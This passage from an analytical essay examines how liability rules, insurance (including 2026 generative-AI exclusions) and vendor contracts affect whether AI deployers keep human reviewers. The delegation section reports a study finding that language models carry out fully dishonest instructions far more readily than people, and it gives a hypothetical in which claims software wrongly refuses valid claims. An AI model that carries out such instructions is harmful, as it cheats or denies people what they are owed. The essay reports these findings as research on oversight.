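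The results on joint liability also complicate the earlier point that this rule raises a solvent deployer's share of the loss. The rule makes it more likely that somebody pays, but it ties each party's payment less closely to how careless it was. Hospitals and insured doctors can usually both pay, so the second effect may have mattered more. The earlier point still holds where the other party is a small AI developer with no money.

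### Changing the standard instead of the penalty

In negligence cases, courts usually judge a doctor by what other doctors customarily do, which may explain why damage caps sometimes seem to have little effect. Frakes and Jena point out that if the law requires only customary care, a smaller penalty gives most doctors no reason to change, since they already provide it. They compare a damage cap to a lower speeding fine, and a new standard of care to a new speed limit.

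They tested both. Using hospital records from 1977 to 2005 and surveys of cancer screening from 1987 to 2008, they found that caps had small and statistically insignificant effects on every measure of quality. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large effect is unlikely.

Changes in the standard of care had much larger effects. Courts in many states used to compare doctors only with others in the same area, so a doctor in a region with poor care could defend herself by showing that her neighbours did the same. About 16 states switched to a national standard during the period. In states where care had been worse than average, the switch came with falls of about 7% in hospital deaths from selected conditions, 42% in avoidable hospital admissions, and a third in both serious injuries to mothers and preventable complications of childbirth. (Some of the published figures are slightly larger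 because they treat changes in logarithms as percentages.) Where care had been better than average, the national standard in effect permitted worse care, but Frakes and Jena found that doctors did not lower their quality.

Declines that large deserve some suspicion, because places with unusually poor results tend to improve anyway. When Frakes and Jena allowed each state its own long-term trend, the effects on hospital deaths and injuries to mothers were no longer statistically significant. The declines in avoidable admissions and preventable complications remained, at about 29% and 34%.

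### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Frakes and Gruber mainly counted the care doctors provided, while Zabinski and Black counted accidents. A hospital could order fewer scans while leaving more sponges inside patients, and each study would detect only one of these changes.

The military comparison may also have missed the kind of carelessness that Zabinski and Black found. A nurse does not clean her hands less thoroughly for active-duty patients, and the same staff treat dependents, who can sue. If a hospital's routines did slip, both groups would suffer and a comparison between them would show little difference. This is an inference from the study's design, but it means the study is better evidence about the decisions doctors make patient by patient than about hospital routines. Caps, by contrast, reduce the liability risk from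 treating any patient in the state.

The size of the legal change varied too. Military immunity removed lawsuits, while a cap removed part of the award and may have prevented some suits. Courtemanche and Garuccio report mixed results for caps and diagnostic testing: one study found fewer X-rays and similar tests, another found more spending on imaging among older patients, and studies of individual states found no effect. Unsurprisingly, the clearest fall in testing comes from military immunity, the most extreme legal change.

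Some people read these studies as showing that liability makes care safer, and others as showing that it leads to checks of little value. Courtemanche and Garuccio favour the second reading for caps on damages, concluding that caps generally reduce the use of health services, apart from diagnostics and obstetrics, without making patients worse off. Their review was funded by the Kentucky Hospital Association, though they state that the views are their own. They also warn that many null results are too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a meaningful one, and that few of the older studies address a recently discovered bias in comparing states that change their laws at different times.

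Both readings can be right about different checks. A check that barely lowers the chance of an accident (a low d) does little good for society, but a doctor may order it anyway because it makes her easier to defend in court, an effect that mock-jury experiments on radiologists examine more directly. A company has the same motive when it keeps reviewers who only absorb blame. When liability falls, a doctor who is mainly protecting herself is likely to drop these checks first. A hospital that becomes less careful in general will also drop checks that prevent accidents, and the accidents in Zabinski and Black's data suggest that some hospitals did.

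### Which kind of review each finding fits

The fall in testing at military hospitals is most relevant to reviews requested case by case, such as a second opinion on an AI system's refusal of a loan. A deployer free of liability would probably ask for fewer second opinions. The effect on ordinary cases might be as hard to detect as it was in the military hospitals. We still would not know whether the missing reviews would have caught a rare disaster, since even millions of patient records could not answer the same question about the missing tests.

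Zabinski and Black's results fit standing routines better, such as a rule that a reviewer reads every file before approving it. If the decline in hospitals was gradual, a deployer whose liability fell might keep its reviewers but let each one handle 60 files an hour instead of 20, leave vacancies unfilled and stop testing whether reviewers notice planted errors. The company could still say that a person checks every decision, while d fell year by year.

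The Caesarean results are the better guide when a deployer earns money from going ahead. A lender that collects a fee on each loan has an incentive to let its software approve doubtful loans, and less liability would strengthen that incentive. The lender might well keep people checking refusals, because a wrong refusal loses it a fee, but stop having them check approvals.

Deployers may react more strongly to liability limits than doctors did in these cases. A doctor who skips a scan usually saves no money, because the patient's insurer would have paid for it, but a deployer that skips review saves the reviewers' wages. Doctors also meet the people they might harm, and many would probably be careful without any law. A doctor's record in a national data bank affects her reputation, so a cap on damages leaves part of her incentive to be careful in place. A deployer whose mistakes harm strangers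 may have no comparable record to protect.

The work on standards of care matters most for review that a court might treat as due care. If courts judge deployers by industry custom, and most of the industry has stopped reviewing decisions, a company without reviewers meets the standard, and larger damages will not persuade it to add them. A law that defines adequate review could do more than a higher penalty. Medicine had an advantage because the national standard held doctors in weaker states to practices that doctors elsewhere already followed, whereas there is not yet an established practice of good AI review for a court to adopt.

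## Laboratory experiments on liability, insolvency and delegation

Field researchers can measure a plant's releases or count a hospital's accidents, but they rarely see how much anyone spent on preventing them. In a laboratory, researchers can set the liability rule and a person's assets, then record every payment that person makes to protect somebody else. These experiments are less realistic, since the people making the safety decisions are usually students and the losses amount to a few euros.

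### Paying to protect a stranger

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 192 students at the University of Jena in Germany. Participants first had to earn their place by adding up numbers, so that they would see the money as their own. Each then received 40 tokens, worth about €6.70, and played a company that might harm another participant. Every round carried a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out the victim's money. Paying one token lowered the chance to 1%, and nobody else could see who had paid. Participants learned whether they were the injurer or the victim only after five rounds, and then played another five.

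Each group played under one of three rules. With no liability, the victim bore the loss. Under strict liability, the injurer compensated the victim up to the amount she had. Under negligence, she owed the same compensation only if she had not paid for safety in the round when the accident happened. The victim had either 30 tokens, which the injurer could always repay in full, or 50, which she could never fully repay. The table shows how often the average participant paid for safety.

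| Rule | Injurer could pay in full | Injurer could not pay in full |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% |

Liability made participants more careful, and the type of liability made little difference. The effect was much smaller than theory predicts for people who care only about money, who would never pay to protect a stranger without liability and would always pay with it. Without liability, participants paid about half the time. Those who described themselves as selfish paid less often than others without liability but not with it, so the rules seem to have worked mainly on them.

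Angelova and colleagues report that care did not depend on whether the injurer could pay in full. This is consistent with Shavell's theory. Care cost one token (C) and reduced the chance of an accident by four percentage points (d), so the break-even loss was 25 tokens, and every injurer had at least 35. As Angelova and colleagues point out, theory therefore predicted that injurers would pay for care whether or not they could cover the full loss. The injurers who could not cover it resembled the company with $1 billion in the earlier $10 billion example, which cannot pay for the accident but has enough to lose to keep its reviewers. With only 30 participants in each group, the comparison could also easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points.

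Care may also change with experience. Angelova and colleagues found no trend over their ten rounds, but they describe an earlier experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter that ran for 35 rounds. Under strict liability, participants took too much care at first and too little by the end, while care under negligence stayed steady. That experiment had no real victim, so participants had less reason to feel guilty about taking too little care.

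A rule may influence people even when the expected penalty for breaking it is small. *Laws and Norms* describes an experiment in which participants could profit from actions that might harm strangers. In some groups, enforcement was too weak to deter anyone who cared only about money. The paper concludes that liability rules strengthened people's concern for others, and that strict liability probably did so more than negligence. If managers respond in the same way, a law that makes deployers liable could do some good even where few victims collect compensation.

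### Injurers with too little to lose

Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021), in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, tested injurers whose assets were too low for care to be profitable. They put 240 students in Strasbourg into pairs representing two companies that polluted the same river. Harm occurred in every round, and care could only reduce it. If neither company took care, the harm was 500 tokens. Each unit of care by either company reduced the harm by about a tenth but also reduced that company's earnings.

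Suppose that a participant has 80 tokens of assets, her partner takes no care, and each is liable for half the harm. If she also takes no care, she loses her assets, but limited liability lets her keep the 90 tokens she earns. If she takes about 16 units of care, the harm falls to 100 tokens and she can pay her half, but her earnings fall to 50, so she ends with 80 + 50 − 50 = 80 tokens. Taking no care leaves her 10 tokens better off and adds 400 tokens to the harm. With assets of 120 tokens, she would take care, because she would end with 120 tokens instead of 90.

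The pairs played 20 rounds under one of two rules. Either each company owed only its own half, or the two companies were jointly and severally liable. The figures below are units of care, with the richer participant first. The socially optimal level was 13 units each.

| Assets of the pair | Rule | Predicted care | Average care | Care in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 55 (both solvent) | Joint and several | 10.7 and 10.7 | 13.1 and 9.0 | 12.4 and 9.1 |
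| 120 and 55 (both solvent) | Own half only | 10.7 and 10.7 | 12.6 and 7.8 | 11.5 and 8.7 |
| 120 and 20 (one solvent) | Joint and several | 19.6 and 0 | 15.9 and 3.1 | 15.6 and 1.6 |
| 120 and 20 (one solvent) | Own half only | 16.1 and 0 | 15.5 and 0.9 | 15.7 and 0 |
| 80 and 20 (neither solvent) | Joint and several | 0 and 0 | 2.1 and 0.6 | 0.1 and 0 |
| 80 and 20 (neither solvent) | Own half only | 0 and 0 | 3.4 and 1.4 | 0.2 and 0.1 |

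Insolvency reduced care almost exactly as theory predicts. Where neither participant could pay, the harm averaged around 400 tokens a round, compared with 60 to 80 where both could. The richer members of the insolvent pairs still took about eight units of care in the first round, but practically none by the last. They had seen the harm and the bill in every round. A deployer guarding against a rare catastrophe would not have that experience, but could calculate the payoffs in advance.

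The results also bear on a wealthy deployer that uses a small developer's model. When her partner had no money, the solvent participant took about as much care under joint and several liability as under the other rule, although she was predicted to take more because she would be paying for both. The partner took slightly more care than predicted under joint liability, which Garcia and colleagues suggest left the solvent participant with less to make up.

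This is good evidence for the judgment-proof problem, but it concerns a precaution limiting the size of a harm that is certain to occur, as a circuit breaker does. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest had predicted this all-or-nothing choice for such precautions.

*Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter, 2016) found that capping liability can increase spending that lowers the probability of an accident. Each of the 160 students had 80 tokens and could spend some of them to protect a victim who had 90. The chance of an accident was about 87% with no spending, 59% with 20 tokens and 38% with 40. Injurers who had to pay the whole loss did best by spending 20. Those who were liable only up to the tokens they had left did equally well with 20 or 40, because an accident would have taken any tokens they hadn't spent. On average, injurers with full liability spent 23.4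 tokens and those with capped liability spent 33.0.

Beard described this effect, which hardly matters when accidents are rare. The extra care also disappeared in two other groups that did not know the odds of an accident, where spending averaged 28.9 tokens with full liability and 28.5 with the cap. Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe either, so deployers have little reason to take the extra care that Lampach and colleagues found in the capped group that knew the odds.

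In most experiments, participants can lose only money that the researchers gave them. In Koch and Schunk's *Limiting Liability?*, an experiment about auditors, participants with unlimited liability could lose their own money. They were more averse to risk, and to unknown odds, than participants with limited liability. Limited liability may therefore reduce care both by shrinking the loss a person considers and by making her less cautious about it.

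### Delegating to a machine

People may also behave differently when they act through a machine. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct AI systems to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. An earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people asked for more cheating when they could choose the examples the machine learned from, or set it a general goal, instead of spelling out what they wanted. It made no difference whether participants had chosen to delegate or had to.

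This experiment measures moral distance, the feeling that somebody or something else did the deed. It cannot show how people would respond to a higher chance of paying damages, but it is relevant to how a deployer might cause harm without ordering it. If an insurer tells its software to cut spending on claims by 10% and the software refuses valid claims, the managers may feel less responsible than if they had written a rule to refuse them.

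Köbis and colleagues also found that large language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions usually reduced this without eliminating it. Some human agents refused, so a person in the process can be a check on the employer as well as on the software. Under the stakes-based argument, a company has no reason to pay for that check. If wrongly refused claims save an insurer more than they cost it in complaints and lawsuits, a reviewer who reverses them loses the company money, however well she does her job.

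### How jurors judge a radiologist who overruled the AI

A reviewer can also affect what a company pays after an accident. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a stroke patient's brain bleed or a chest abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The control group heard nothing about AI, and four other groups received different information about an AI system's reading of the scan.

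In the study, published in *NEJM AI*, jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had detected what the radiologist missed, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Telling jurors the system's error rates reduced this effect, presumably because ignoring a warning is easier to excuse when the system often raises false alarms. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that jurors were more lenient when the radiologist and the AI had agreed.

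A reviewer can therefore increase the share of the loss that a deployer pays, whereas a reviewer who absorbs the blame reduces it. The company with $20 billion has an AI system with a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. If the company would pay 6% of the loss, it expects to pay $6 million a year without reviewers. Reviewers halve the chance of an accident, so at the same share they would save the company $3 million a year, more than their $2 million cost. But suppose that in most of the remaining accidents a reviewer dismissed a correct warning, and that juries then make the company pay 9%. The company now expects to pay $4.5 million with reviewers, a saving of only $1.5 million, so it drops them. This raises society's expected accident losses by $50 million a year.

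Jurors' leniency towards reviewers who agree with the AI creates a problem even if the company keeps its reviewers. A reviewer who always accepts the AI's answer never has to explain to a jury why she overruled it. Deferring therefore makes both her and the company safer in court, although her value lies in the cases where she overrules the AI.

The same team later tested a way around this. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. For one group, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had, and for the other, the radiologist read it twice. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, argues that changing the workflow in this way can protect the radiologist. AJMC (2026), a managed care publication, notes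 that a double read might not help when the AI also misses the abnormality. Hospitals thus have a legal reason to pay for more human checking, as they did for defensive tests, but these mock verdicts cannot show whether the second reading catches more bleeds.

None of this evidence compares having a human reviewer with having none. Every case had a radiologist, and jurors judged the radiologist, not the hospital. They might be much harsher on a hospital that let software read scans alone.

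### From students to companies

Ordinary people are a reasonable sample for a mock jury, because real juries consist of them. Students are a less obvious stand-in for companies, but Garcia and colleagues could show that low assets caused the drop in care, because they assigned the assets themselves. Outside the laboratory, a company with few assets may also be badly managed, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two on care.

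The amounts people spent are a much weaker guide to how companies would behave. Under strict liability with a 30-token loss, paying one token for safety saved Angelova and colleagues' participants 1.2 tokens on average. The net gain was worth only about three euro cents, which is easy to overlook, so the experiment may understate how strongly a company would react to millions of dollars of liability. Protecting a stranger cost about 17 cents a round, whereas review in the $10 billion example costs $2 million a year. A company that pays such a sum out of kindness may lose business to one that does not. The students faced no such competition, so they probably took more care without liability than a company would for the same reason.

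Students also spend their own money and decide alone, unlike most managers. An hour-long laboratory session cannot reproduce tail risk either. The rarest accident in these experiments had a 1% chance per round, and participants could see others have accidents.

No participant in these experiments decided whether to keep a human check on an AI system. An experiment on that choice would give managers a system with a known error rate, charge them for keeping a reviewer, and vary their assets and the share of any loss they would pay. Some managers would need to have less than C/d to lose, since none of the injurers in Jena had so little at stake.

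## What insurance policies, contracts and company filings show

Unlike the students in these experiments, a company can insure against some of its losses. This can create moral hazard, where the company is less careful because it no longer bears those losses itself. Insurance can also make a company more careful if the insurer charges less to companies that take precautions or refuses to cover those that do not.

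### How premiums affect review

The payments company described earlier might keep human review or drop it. Its software could make a $50 million error, and review lowers the yearly chance of this from 3% to 2% at a cost of $300,000 a year. If the company can afford the whole loss, a fair premium, equal to the insurer's expected payout, is $1.5 million a year without review and $1 million with it.

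| Insurance | What review saves the company in a year | Does it keep review? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, same premium with or without review | $0 | No |
| Same premium either way, company pays the first $10 million | $100,000 | No |
| Full cover, premium reflects half of the fall in risk | $250,000 | No |
| Full cover, premium reflects all of the fall in risk | $500,000 | Yes |

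If the premium doesn't depend on whether the company keeps human review, leaving the company to pay part of the loss encourages review only if that part is large. Here it would have to be $30 million.

According to Trout, the outcome depends on whether moral hazard, which grows with the amount of cover, outweighs the insurer's efforts to reduce losses. An insurer can price each customer's risk, monitor customers, make precautions a condition of cover, and refuse to pay those who break the conditions. LawAI, a research institute, explains that insurers benefit from reducing risk because it lets them attract customers with lower premiums, and because every accident they help to prevent after selling a policy saves them money. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and install devices that record how people drive.

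Moral hazard matters less when an accident would cost more than the insurance and the company's assets together. In the $10 billion example, the company with $300 million would lose everything in an accident even with a $50 million policy, so review is worth $1.5 million a year to it even if the premium doesn't depend on review. If the premium does depend on review, it falls from $500,000 to $250,000 a year, because review halves the 1% yearly chance of an accident. Review is then worth $1.75 million a year, but it costs $2 million, so the company drops it.

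A policy priced in this way has the same effect as extra assets. If M is the most the policy will pay, and the loss is larger than A and M together, review is worth:

d × (A + M)

The company with $300 million would need a $100 million policy to break even. A $50 million policy would change the decision only for companies with between $350 million and $400 million to lose. Shavell showed that such a company also has little reason to buy the policy.

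The company might buy a policy if a customer insisted. Suppose a bank deals only with insured suppliers, its contract earns the company $1 million a year, and the insurer will not cover the company without human review. Dropping review would save the $250,000 premium, but the company would lose the contract and its expected accident losses would rise by $1.5 million. Review is now worth $2.25 million a year to the company, so the company keeps it. An insurer's refusal to cover a company without review can therefore give it a stronger incentive to keep review than the price of the policy does.

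### Policies that cover AI without mentioning it

Most business insurance dates from before companies used much AI and neither includes nor excludes it. Insurers call this silent cover. *A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), an article by the law firm Jones Day, notes for example that a general liability policy, which covers ordinary claims by outsiders for injury or damage, may cover an autonomous vehicle accident, and an employment policy may cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover fall under silent cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times.

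Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks. This is close to the second row of the table, where the insurer pays for the AI system's mistakes but charges the same premium whether or not anyone checks its decisions. A deployer with silent cover therefore has less reason to keep human review than its possible losses suggest, at least for losses within the policy's limit. It still has some reason to keep review, because the insurer may raise the premium after a claim and mistakes may drive customers away.

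Insurers would struggle to reflect human review in their premiums. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and reported that insurers are far removed from their customers' use of AI and collect little data about it. Allen says that a company knows how disciplined it is about keeping people in the loop, but its insurer does not. He adds that the companies with the riskiest systems are the keenest to buy cover, which makes insurers more reluctant to sell it.

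### Exclusions since January 2026

Insurers have started to remove silent cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that insurers across the United States use. Its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Verisk's description of the main ones:

| Form | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
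|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy for products and completed work |

Insurers have quickly secured the right to use these forms. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had found 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Allen reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI.

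These figures count filings, not policies, and an insurer that files in ten states appears at least ten times. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, and it has said it has no plans to use the exclusion. A Verisk vice president who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Brokers are also resisting the exclusions. Marsh, the largest, told insurers that it would advise its clients to go elsewhere if those insurers imposed AI exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, an article by lawyers who advise policyholders, calls the rollout limited so far. Insurers clearly want the option to exclude AI, but nobody has shown how many deployers have lost cover.

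Allen also reproduces an analysis, adapted from Aon's work, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 show cover, 9 show limited cover and 90 show none. He reads this as evidence of how much insurers leave out, but it overstates the gap because different policies are supposed to cover different things. Even if exactly one type of policy fully covered each risk, 98 combinations would still show no cover.

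The exclusions apply to a company's use of AI, even if a person checked the result. Rosanes gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer may be able to refuse the claim. Having an engineer check the estimate would make an error less likely but would not restore the cover. A broader exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that content came from someone else's AI system, so it can exclude claims arising from a reviewer's mistake as well as the software's.

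### What happens to review when cover disappears

Losing insurance can make a company more careful. Suppose the payments company has silent cover for the full $50 million and its premium doesn't depend on review. It has no financial reason to keep its reviewers. If its insurer then excludes AI, the company bears the loss itself, review becomes worth $500,000 a year, and it hires reviewers again. An exclusion therefore supports the stakes-based argument for a company that can afford to cover its own losses. Bloomberg Law similarly advises policyholders to use human oversight of AI agents, among other controls, because insurance may not cover every loss.

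The result is different if the payments company has only $20 million, because even without insurance, review costs more than it is worth to the company. The company still goes without reviewers, but its victims can now collect at most $20 million instead of $50 million. Losing insurance may even make a company less careful if its premium already reflected review. In the $10 billion example, losing the $50 million policy lowers the value of review from $1.75 million to $1.5 million.

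A company without cover may also decide not to use the system at all. The payments company with $20 million and no reviewers expects to lose $600,000 a year, so it will stop using the software if the software earns it less than that. Allen expects this reaction to be common, and thinks many companies will treat uninsurable uses of AI almost as if they were illegal. He is mainly concerned that exclusions will slow adoption. Slower adoption is harmful if the systems are worth using, but society should want it if their risks exceed their benefits.

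Berkley's exclusion applies to directors and officers insurance, which pays when someone sues a company's executives, so executives could lose some of their own money unless the company agreed to pay for them. The investor David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny executives this cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That might make executives act on such reports, but it might equally make them discourage staff from writing anything down, as DuPont did.

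### How much AI insurance a company can buy

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. A Munich Re spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million. Allen gives limits of $25 million for Armilla and $50 million for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. A $50 million limit would cover the payments company's whole loss but only 0.5 per cent of the loss from the $10 billion accident, so these policies could already affect review where the possible error is of moderate size.

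Whether insurers reward human review depends on what they examine. Munich Re and its customer agree on an error rate for a particular use of an AI system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. This rewards a company for choosing a more accurate model, but perhaps not for checking the model's output, unless the agreed rate counts only errors that remain after review. Beazley, another insurer, asks companies structured questions about how they govern their AI before covering them, which comes closer to basing the price on human review. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Many deployers use such services, and Allen notes that their systems are harder for an insurer to inspect.

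Insurers have sometimes improved safety in this way. Allen says building owners follow fire codes mainly because they cannot otherwise get fire insurance. Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging example. According to Allen, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. The insurers set shallow requirements, enforced them inconsistently and routinely reimbursed ransom payments. Allen blames the lack of tools for seeing inside a customer's systems.

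Human review has the same weakness, because reviewers who approve everything look the same on an application form as careful ones. An insurer would learn more by planting errors among the decisions and counting how many the reviewers stop. This test would measure something close to d, but it would cost money, and a rival insurer that skipped it could charge less.

Allen cites the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risks. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

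### Many claims from one faulty model

Insurers worry most that thousands of their customers use the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. They cannot price one fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Ordinary software failed in this way in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world.

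Suppose an insurer sells $10 million policies to 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, there will be more than 20 in a year less than once in 500 years, so the insurer can hold a few hundred million dollars in reserve and be fairly safe. Now suppose that all 1,000 deployers use one model and every claim comes from the same fault. The insurer still pays an average of $100 million a year, but it owes $10 billion about once a century and nothing in other years. It needs far more capital to sell the same policies, and most insurers would rather limit the cover or exclude AI.

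*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, identifies reliance on shared models as the one new problem among the hardest cases. If shared models do limit the market, as the paper argues, insurers will probably begin by capping their total payments for failures of a shared model or excluding failures at a model's provider. According to the paper, the next 12 to 24 months should test this. Insurers have faced losses of this type from terrorism and nuclear accidents, and governments ended up bearing part of them.

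The example also suggests, though it doesn't establish, that shared faults make human review more valuable to an insurer. If each deployer's reviewers had an independent 50% chance of catching the fault, the bad year would cost the insurer about $5 billion instead of $10 billion. That would lower its average yearly loss by $50 million. The insurer could also hold $5 billion less in reserve, saving another $250 million a year if holding capital costs 5% annually. An insurer of many deployers therefore has a stronger reason to demand review than any one deployer's expected losses imply. But it would have to verify 1,000 separate groups of reviewers, and reviewers at different companies may all believe the same convincing mistake.

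### What OpenAI and Anthropic can insure

Companies that build AI models can buy more insurance than most deployers, but still little compared with what they might owe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, The Decoder's summary of that report, OpenAI was considering setting aside money for lawsuits from the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. Anthropic was already paying part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own money.

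Cover of $300 million is only 0.5% of $60 billion, so it can hardly have made OpenAI less careful about very large losses. Allen reports that both companies have also explored captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive leaves the loss with the same owners, so it creates little moral hazard, but no outside insurer checks the company's precautions.

Anthropic published its registration statement for a stock market listing, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, has the capacity to cover, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. In passages that the National Law Review quotes, Anthropic also said it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, which would leave it with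 "potentially significant uninsured losses". It warned in its summary of risks that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Statements like these are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect to happen. Companies list almost every risk they can think of before selling shares, partly because investors may sue over one that they left out. But insurers also say there isn't enough cover available. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His company would benefit from more demand for such policies, but he was admitting that his industry cannot meet it.

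According to the newsletter thezvi, the filing also lists $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, a total of $131.7 billion. Anthropic could pay for the $10 billion accident 13 times over. Without insurance, it would bear that cost itself, so it has a full financial incentive to prevent such an accident, to the extent that the law would hold it liable.

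For larger losses, the answer depends on whether Anthropic's cash or its market value is the right measure of what it has to lose. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion loss, review was worth its cost only if the company had at least $200 billion to lose. Anthropic has less cash than that, and it has promised to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Press reports put its possible market value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so its shareholders have more to lose. They would have good reason to care about a $1 trillion accident if they expected it to destroy the company. Anthropic also mentions existential risks to humanity, and no company has enough assets to cover those.

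### What AI vendors' contracts leave with the deployer

Companies that sell access to AI models limit what they owe the businesses that buy it. Allen quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap its total liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous 12 months. He says that Anthropic and other providers offer comparable terms, and that providers generally give no warranty of a model's performance.

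The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to indemnify customers, or cover their costs, if somebody claims that the model's output infringes a copyright or similar right. Allen lists death, injury, discrimination, defamation, fraud and regulatory penalties among the losses that these promises don't cover. Human review exists largely to prevent such losses.

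If a model that costs a deployer $100,000 a year causes it a $50 million loss, the deployer can recover at most $100,000 from the developer, or 0.2% of the loss. If the payments company could recover the whole $50 million, it would have no more reason to check payments than if it had full insurance at a flat premium. With the cap, it bears $49.9 million of the loss itself, which gives it more reason to keep its reviewers. Vendors' contracts thus strengthen the stakes-based argument for deployers that can pay for their own mistakes.

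The cap also gives the developer less reason to make the model safer, though the developer may be the only party that can do so cheaply. Suppose 1,000 deployers each pay $100,000 a year for the same model, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss caused by it. For $1 million a year, the developer could retrain the model and halve that chance for everyone, saving the deployers almost $50 million a year in total. But the developer owes each deployer at most $100,000, so retraining would save it only $500,000 a year in payments. Human review could also halve the chance at each deployer, but if it costs a deployer $100,000 a year and saves it about $50,000, no deployer will pay for it.

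The developer might still retrain the model to please its customers. An extra $500 a year from each deployer would make up the difference, and each would gain far more than that. This works only if deployers can tell that the model has become safer and could switch to another supplier. Allen reports that even large companies often accept terms from AI vendors that they would refuse from anyone else, because there are so few frontier models.

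Deployers can also limit their liability by writing similar caps into their contracts with customers. Allen concludes that risk moves down the chain until it reaches small businesses and consumers, who have the least money to absorb it. In December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found a similar pattern in the United Kingdom, where standard clauses move liability away from the large AI vendors. A contract normally cannot bind someone who did not sign it, so a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot can still try to sue the developer directly, but she would face the problems of proof that keep a defendant's share of the loss low.

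### What companies have told surveyors

Surveys could show whether companies keep human review because they fear liability, but the ones Allen cites were designed to answer other questions. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90% said they needed cover against AI threats, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for a policy that explicitly included generative AI. These answers suggest that companies expect to bear some AI losses, which the stakes-based argument requires, but they don't show whether companies would keep their reviewers once insured. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed insurance professionals about underwriting, so its results don't cover deployers' staffing decisions.

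Asking companies why they have reviewers would not settle whether liability is the reason. A manager might sincerely name safety, regulation, customers' expectations and legal risk without knowing which one the reviewers' jobs depend on. A survey would have to isolate liability, for example by asking how many reviewers the company would keep if an insurer paid for every error at an unchanged premium. Managers may not answer honestly, because their answers could appear in a later lawsuit.

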